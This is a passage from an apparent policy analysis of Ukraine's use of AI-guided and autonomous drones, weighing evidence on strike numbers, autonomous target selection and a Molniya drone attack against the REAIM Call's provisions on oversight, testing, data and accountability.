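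The official strike counts cover all types of drone. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports 819,737 successful strikes in 2025. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then defence minister, said drone video had confirmed that figure. The monthly number rose from 105,800 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, according to ministry figures in Kyiv Independent (2026). *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Fedorov, who resigned in July, later said drones accounted for more than 95% of battlefield strikes. None of these figures measures the use of AI. Video can confirm that a drone hit something, but the impact looks much the same whether a pilot or software was steering.

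The best figure for AI drones in 2026 covers only the Hornet. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The claim comes from one unnamed defence source, who spoke to the military publisher Janes in early September. If Ukraine's drones kept up their June rate, they made about 600,000 successful strikes in three months, so Hornets could account for less than 2% of them even if nearly every one hit. This share leaves out all the small drones with terminal guidance, so it is not an estimate for AI drones in general. It suggests that drones able to select targets are still a small part of the drone war, though a much larger one than in 2024.

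Nearly all figures on success rates come from CSIS. Its study reports that manually piloted strikes succeed around 10 to 20% of the time and strikes with autonomous navigation around 70 to 80%. It describes the latter as three to four times more likely to succeed, which is right if manual pilots succeed 20% of the time, but at 10% they would be seven to eight times more likely. The study also reports that with autonomous navigation, units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the success rates, since a 10 to 20% rate means five to ten attempts per success on average. But both sets of figures probably come from the same interviews, so neither confirms the other.

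The interviewees used or sold the equipment, and the study presents no controlled comparison. Units may have saved the better drones for better pilots or easier targets. CSIS also notes that the precision was not very high and that Ukrainian forces counted on hitting within a "reasonable radius" rather than a specific point. A large improvement is still plausible because jamming had been bringing down so many drones. The exact rates are much less certain, and they apply to early 2025.

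Makers' claims are even weaker evidence. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective". A pilot who already succeeds one time in ten can improve that rate at most tenfold, so the figure either measures something else or is marketing exaggeration.

RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026) reports that the ministry credits AI with helping its forces quadruple their destruction of Russian equipment and supply routes far behind the front. Even if the increase is accurate, AI was only one of several changes. The Azov officer told Altman that in the same months units had added satellite links, modified the engines and begun sending cheap drones on missions that had required expensive ones. He also estimated that jamming, the problem terminal guidance solves best, made up only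 about 10% of Russian efforts against drones.

### Attacks without human target selection

Bondar told Nover in early 2025 that Ukraine had no "killer robots" on the battlefield (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Her study found that people still made the decisions to engage targets. In May 2026 Creutz, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, still considered it unclear whether fully autonomous weapons had killed anyone on any battlefield. But Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons are causing daily casualties in this war.

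Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Bondar's study reserves "autonomy" for systems that can achieve goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. Under the usual working definition of an autonomous weapon, though, a Hornet that picks a lorry on its assigned road without anyone's approval would qualify, however simple its software. Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of autonomy, and according to CSIS its military often calls any unmanned system "autonomous".

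The best-documented attack was by a Russian Molniya drone, which exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Operators directed the drone to the station, and on the final approach its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, selected a target autonomously, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone failed to get round a nearby building and did not reach the tanks. Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

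There is fairly strong physical evidence that the drones in the attack could not receive instructions, so no operator could have approved their final choice of target. Meduza reports that they had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the group of about six was transmitting no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, and because one was unencrypted, they could examine its terrain images and the code for recognising targets.

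The investigators, however, were Ukrainian experts and officials with an obvious interest in the finding. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Nvidia confirmed what the hardware was, but that does not show what the software did. Whether the software selected the target also depends on what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software chose only where to hit it, but if it was the tanks, the software selected them. The second reading fits the working definition better, because the software was looking for a kind of object rather than following one that an operator had marked.

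Russia has probably continued using autonomous drones. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Autonomous guidance can mean navigation alone, so the drones that struck Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets.

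The most direct evidence for Ukraine is Fedorov's statement, made about two weeks after he left the defence ministry, that its forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. The statement is more credible than a manufacturer's claim because he was in a position to know and it hardly served Ukraine's diplomatic interest. Meduza, which relays it, adds that nobody had reported any deaths from those attacks. This does not establish what the drones attacked, whether they hit it or whether an operator was watching. In September, *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, still said that the technology could not fully replace the operator.

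On this evidence, Ukraine has very probably launched drones that were allowed to select their own targets, at least in tests, but no particular attack is confirmed. Confirming one would be harder than in Zaporizhzhia, where the missing antennas ruled out an operator. Hornets carry communications equipment, so a wreck would show only that someone could have approved the strike. An investigator would need the unit's records to find out whether anyone did.

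## How Ukraine's practice compares with the Call's terms

Ukraine's known practice contradicts almost nothing in the Call, mainly because its terms are so undemanding. Six of its paragraphs can be compared with practice, but endorsers make a promise about their own conduct only in paragraph 6, and they promise only to try. Ukrainian military lawyers have helped write much stricter guidelines for drone units, and some reported uses of Ukraine's drones would depart from them. Public evidence is thinnest on testing, legal review and what happens after a mistaken strike.

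| Paragraph | What endorsers state | Force | Ukrainian evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | They "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable | Promise of effort | Criminal liability in law; no known inquiry into a mistaken AI-aided strike |
| 8 | Late adoption of AI may bring military disadvantage, and premature adoption may cause harm | Shared view | Fast buying and combat trials; no published limit on errors |
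| 10 | Data use should be lawful, with mechanisms for protection and quality | View of what should happen | Detailed access rules; quality rules still in development |
| 12 | Safeguards and human oversight are important | Shared view | Strict guidelines; practice seems to vary |
| 13 | Users should sufficiently understand AI systems | View of what should happen | Training in the law of war; little evidence of training in the software's limits |
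| 19 | States should develop national frameworks, strategies and principles | Invitation | Several documents, one a draft |

### National rules and strategy

Ukraine has done the most on paragraph 19 of the Call, although some of that work predates it. In 2020 the government approved a concept for developing AI that covered weapons, command and control, and the analysis of combat information, according to a 2024 report on humanitarian law by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

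A newer strategy from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, runs to 2030. It includes plans for ethical and legal working groups, training for commanders and operators, and a framework, based on wartime experience, for the responsible use of AI and autonomous weapons. The English text is a draft, and the Ukrainian version, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, has blanks for the date and number of the Cabinet's approval, so it is unclear whether the strategy is in force. The armed forces have separately approved a concept for using AI and formed units to test it in combat, according to dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI*, but they do not seem to have published the concept.

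The most detailed rules are in *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet of guidelines from the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call. Two of its four authors are lawyers at the command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, and the defence ministry's legal staff advised them. The guidelines are recommendations, though some of the rules they restate, such as the ban on attacking civilians, already bind Ukraine. The booklet warns that the armed forces lack clear regulations on unmanned systems, which creates a risk of violations.

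Ukraine has done what paragraph 19 invites states to do, but the Call probably had little to do with it. The draft strategy's list of international frameworks that Ukraine has adopted includes the Bletchley Declaration but neither the Call nor the Political Declaration. An annex to the guidelines lists 16 international standards, from Red Cross papers to a Danish military manual, but no REAIM text.

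### Who answers for a strike

The Call does not specify in paragraph 6 who should be accountable, to whom or for what. As written, Ukrainian law covers much of this. The Criminal Code punishes war crimes, and under the Geneva Call guidelines, using an autonomous system does not remove criminal responsibility for them. That responsibility can fall on an operator who carries out an unlawful attack, a commander who orders one, or a commander who should have known about one and failed to act.

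Criminal law is much less useful for honest errors. Suppose a drone's software mistakes a civilian van for a military lorry, and an operator who has two seconds to look approves the attack. An honest mistake is generally not a war crime, so there may be nobody to prosecute. Accountability then depends on whether the unit notices the error, finds out why it happened and changes something. The guidelines recommend that units do this by keeping mission logs and video, checking for civilian casualties after a strike and regularly analysing the results.

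How often units do so is unknown. *Ukraine's New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* (2025), written by two defence ministry lawyers for Articles of War, describes the 2024 report's chapter on how Ukraine investigates and prosecutes violations by its own troops. But not every mistake is a violation, and Ukraine does not seem to have published an inquiry into any mistaken strike that involved AI. *Application of the norms of international humanitarian law during armed conflict* (Voluiko, 2026), a study for the National Guard's institute in Kyiv, recommends new mechanisms for control and accountability.

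### Oversight when the link fails

The phrase in paragraph 12 about people's limited time and capacity can support opposite arguments. If a pilot with several drones cannot check every target, one government could argue that less oversight is appropriate, and another that the pilot needs stronger safeguards, such as a limit on where the drones can attack.

The Ukrainian guidelines are far more specific than the Call. Their definition of an autonomous drone is close to the usual working definition of an autonomous weapon, and they require "meaningful human control" over both the selection of the target and the moment of attack. Units must not use such drones in densely populated areas except out of imperative military necessity. The guidelines recommend using them only where it is known how many civilians are present and a person can monitor the situation continuously and intervene. A drone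 that loses contact should switch to a safe mode, which could mean returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself.

The advice on lost contact conflicts with one of the main attractions of AI drones, their ability to finish an attack despite jamming. The definition covers a Hornet that finds its own target, but probably not a drone that has locked on to a lorry its pilot chose, because that drone does not select the target. George Barros describes a Hornet selecting targets without a connection, which is nearly the opposite of a safe mode. Units could still follow the guidelines by setting the drone to abort if it loses contact.

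The guidelines also include a checklist on which the crew confirms, before launch, that the operator "retains final decision on engagement". However, a superior commander can authorise a launch even if the crew has not confirmed every point. This exception could cover the Azov officer's "if necessary".

### Testing and legal review

In paragraph 8, the endorsers weigh the danger of adopting AI too late against the danger of adopting it without enough "research, testing and assurance". They "see the need" to exchange more lessons about reducing risk but make no commitments.

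Ukraine has acted on the danger of adopting new technology too late. Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a procedure the government adopted in April 2026. The defence ministry identifies a problem at the front, buys a limited quantity of a new product under simplified rules and gives it to selected units to use in combat. The units' experience goes into a report on whether the product performs as its maker claimed, solves the problem and deserves wider use. If the report is positive, the ministry can register the product and supply it on a larger scale.

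Combat is therefore part of the test. Asters lists neither a legal review nor a measure of civilian harm among the steps, though a summary for manufacturers could easily omit work that the ministry does itself. The ministry can also test software away from the front. Its AI centre is developing simulation environments, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defense AI Center "A1"*, and companies can validate their models on combat footage.

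Legal review is already a binding duty, whatever the Call's status. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. In its 2024 report, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described a planned commission of a lawyer, a doctor and a weapons specialist that would check each weapon first against specific treaty bans and then against the general principles of humanitarian law. The ministry expected to adopt this system by the end of 2024, and its lawyers were reviewing weapons case by case in the meantime. There seems to be no public confirmation that the ministry adopted the system.

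One of those reviews covered three explosive devices for use against infantry, the PVP-50, PVP-100 and PVP-200. The lawyers concluded that the treaty banning anti-personnel mines did not apply as long as soldiers controlled the devices remotely and nobody could fit a detonator that the victim would set off. Human control was decisive under that treaty, but no treaty makes it decisive for drones, so a review of a Hornet would depend mostly on general principles, above all whether it can distinguish military targets from civilians. The planned commission has no software specialist to help with that question. The drone guidelines only recommend an Article 36 review before an autonomous system enters combat, which suggests that such reviews were not yet routine.

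### Battlefield data

Under paragraph 10 of the Call, states should handle data lawfully and set up "adequate data protection and data quality governance mechanisms", including for training data. Ukraine has an unusually large amount of such data. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, its Ministry of Defence reports millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights.

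Under a government resolution of March 2026, companies and foreign defence authorities can use the ministry's software to train models on this material but cannot extract or copy it. Asters reports that each company must sign an agreement covering the territory and period of use, confidentiality, monitoring and liability. Russia is excluded, as are offshore zones and states under certain EU restrictions on military transfers. Ukrainian companies also have the Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on Palantir's software, according to Digital State's *Ukraine launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to train AI models*. The Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 companies have access and use images of aerial targets in particular.

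These terms protect Ukraine's secrets well. They cover data quality in less detail, and the ministry is still developing common rules for it. Software trained on thousands of tanks and very few civilian vans may recognise tanks reliably but still misjudge vans. Asters also lists no condition requiring a foreign partner to keep a person in control of a weapon trained on Ukrainian data, although an individual agreement could include one.

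### What operators know about the software

In paragraph 13, the endorsers recognise that personnel should understand an AI system's limitations, including biases in its data, and learn how far to rely on it. An operator who has seen the software identify 99 lorries correctly, for example, may approve the hundredth identification without checking it properly.

Ukrainian soldiers are legally required to know humanitarian law, and Geneva Call helps train them in it, according to Swissinfo's *How Ukraine's army is learning to protect civilians*. This training doesn't teach operators when a particular model fails. The drone guidelines recommend a specialised course for operators of autonomous systems, including emergency termination and the risks of autonomous decisions, but it is unclear whether units provide it. Voluiko recommends a humanitarian-law module for mobilised troops, so even the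 basic legal training may have gaps.

The draft national strategy sets a target of training 500 defence specialists at AI centres by 2028 and 2,000 by 2030. It gives no figure for 2026 because no baseline data exist. In a draft operational plan, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation schedules a separate AI talent programme for December 2027, well after the Hornet entered wide use.

### Three readings of the evidence

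Defenders of Ukraine's practice can argue that it fits the Call. The endorsers accept in paragraph 8 that a state that adopts military AI slowly may suffer militarily, and Ukraine is fighting a larger enemy. Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press (2026) that Ukraine must make decisions faster than its enemy. In most documented attacks a person still chooses the target, often while watching live video, and so may know more about the target than an artillery crew would. The ministry also wrote in 2024 that drones let a crew change or cancel a mission in real time. But this advantage disappears if the link fails or the software chooses the target. The argument is strong for image analysis and most terminal guidance, but much weaker for a Hornet in hunting mode.

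On a more critical reading, growing autonomy strains paragraphs 6 and 12. Ukrainian officials speak openly about moving toward more autonomy. When Mykhailo Fedorov announced the data-sharing scheme, he described the task as enhancing "the autonomy of drones and other combat systems". Andrii Lebedenko, a deputy commander-in-chief, said the future of the battlefield depends on automated decision-making, according to Ukrinform's *Battlefield future depends on full system integration and decision automation* (2026). In an August paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross warns that users of autonomous weapons probably "will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where" (ICRC, 2026). The warning is about such weapons in general, not Ukraine's in particular. If it is right, a commander could be formally responsible for attacks he did not foresee in any detail.

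The counterargument is that a commander who chooses a road and a type of vehicle has made a decision he can answer for. Plans for more autonomy also differ from present practice, and in the same statement Fedorov spoke of systems that help inform decisions. The trend can fairly be said to strain the Call's terms, but not to breach them, because the Call sets no minimum level of control.

On a third reading, compliance with the Call means very little. Criticising the summit's text, Jessica Dorsey told Sterling in 2023 that states could develop military AI however they liked, provided they could call it "responsible". Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, also found the Call's invitations too weak and suggested that countries prepare roadmaps for the next summit to check. Ukraine's case supports both critics, because it is hard to think of a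 realistic Ukrainian policy that would clearly contradict the Call, other than an order that nobody is responsible for what the software selects.

The best evidence against this view is that governments hesitate to endorse such texts. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed its declaration on the day, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, which relays a Reuters report. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies. They would have had little reason to hesitate if they thought endorsement had no consequences. But the 2026 declaration is more concrete than the Call, so Dorsey's criticism of the Call still seems right, and Ukraine's compliance with the Call is only weak evidence that Ukraine uses AI responsibly.

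### Choosing a target before launch

Whether a choice before launch counts as oversight depends heavily on what the person chooses. A pilot who selects one lorry 500 metres away has seen it, and only seconds pass before impact. A commander who tells a drone to attack fuel lorries on a ten-kilometre stretch of road during the next half-hour has not seen any of the vehicles it might hit. He has to predict what will drive past, which he may do well if the army has closed the road to civilians but poorly if civilians use similar lorries there.

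Armed forces have long accepted some choices of this second kind. ICRC (2026), a legal study from March, notes that they already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that armed forces are loosening those limits. Choosing an area and target type could reasonably count as oversight only if someone has recently checked for civilians and the drone can search only briefly and within fixed boundaries. Some Hornet missions might meet these conditions. The Ukrainian guidelines would still call for human control at the moment of attack, so the commander's choice would not be enough under them.

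### Testing at wartime speed

The draft strategy aims to reduce the time from a confirmed need to deployment in the field to under 12 weeks by 2028 and under eight by 2030. A short combat trial can show that a drone hits tanks, but it is a poor way to find rare mistakes about civilians. If the software wrongly marked one civilian vehicle in 200 as a target, and the drones encountered 50 civilian vehicles during the trial, there would be a 78% chance that no such error appeared. Testers would need about 600 independent encounters without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 200.

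Eight weeks can still be enough, because testers can run the software on stored footage, and Ukraine has millions of frames. The footage would need to show enough different civilian vehicles in varied weather, since many frames of the same van count as little more than one encounter. Testers would also have to repeat the test whenever developers retrained the model. All of this is feasible during a war. The public record does not include a maximum error rate that a system must meet before units use it around civilians.

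Delay is also risky, since soldiers may die while a useful system awaits approval. The ministry could reduce that risk by approving a drone first for empty stretches of the front and only later for roads with civilian traffic. The A Coruña text, which Ukraine endorsed, already asks states to limit each system to the uses for which it has passed its tests.

### Restraint without a Russian promise

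At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". In the standard version, each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both accepted it. According to UNN, he was concerned that governments want responsible limits but are unwilling to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. He also said that Russia and China were moving very fast, so it was necessary both to develop rapidly and to keep working on responsible use.

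The dilemma applies to only some of the restraints. A rule that every drone must abort when it loses contact would hurt Ukraine militarily, because Russia could then defeat the drones by jamming them. Reviewing a weapon's legality, recording errors and testing software on images of civilian vehicles would burden Ukraine far less, and better recognition would also mean fewer wasted drones. Russia's conduct is therefore a poor argument against these measures, though it is a serious one against the abort rule.

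Ukraine did not make its support for the Call conditional on Russia's. It supported the text knowing that the organisers had not invited Russia, and its duties under humanitarian law do not lapse when Russia breaks that law. Ukrainian officials often stress the moral difference between the two sides. In Ukrinform's *Ukraine among world leaders in battlefield tech development, testing*, deputy defence minister Chernohorenko contrasts Ukraine's use of AI to save lives with Russia's use of AI in drones that hit hospitals and schools. The contrast is relevant to what each side intends to attack, but it does not show how well either side's software avoids mistakes.

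Ukraine has previously limited its use of a weapon without a matching promise from Russia. It is not a party to the treaty banning cluster munitions, yet in July 2023 its defence ministry ordered forces to use them only away from populated areas, register each use and mark the location on a map. The ministry attributes the order partly to "political commitments". The United States agreed to supply cluster munitions that month, so these commitments probably included Ukraine's assurances to the United States.

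Ukraine could issue a similar order for drones that select their own targets, and it has a reason to do so regardless of what Russia does. Many of the supply roads its drones attack run through occupied Ukrainian territory, where the civilians the software might mistake for targets are mostly Ukrainians.
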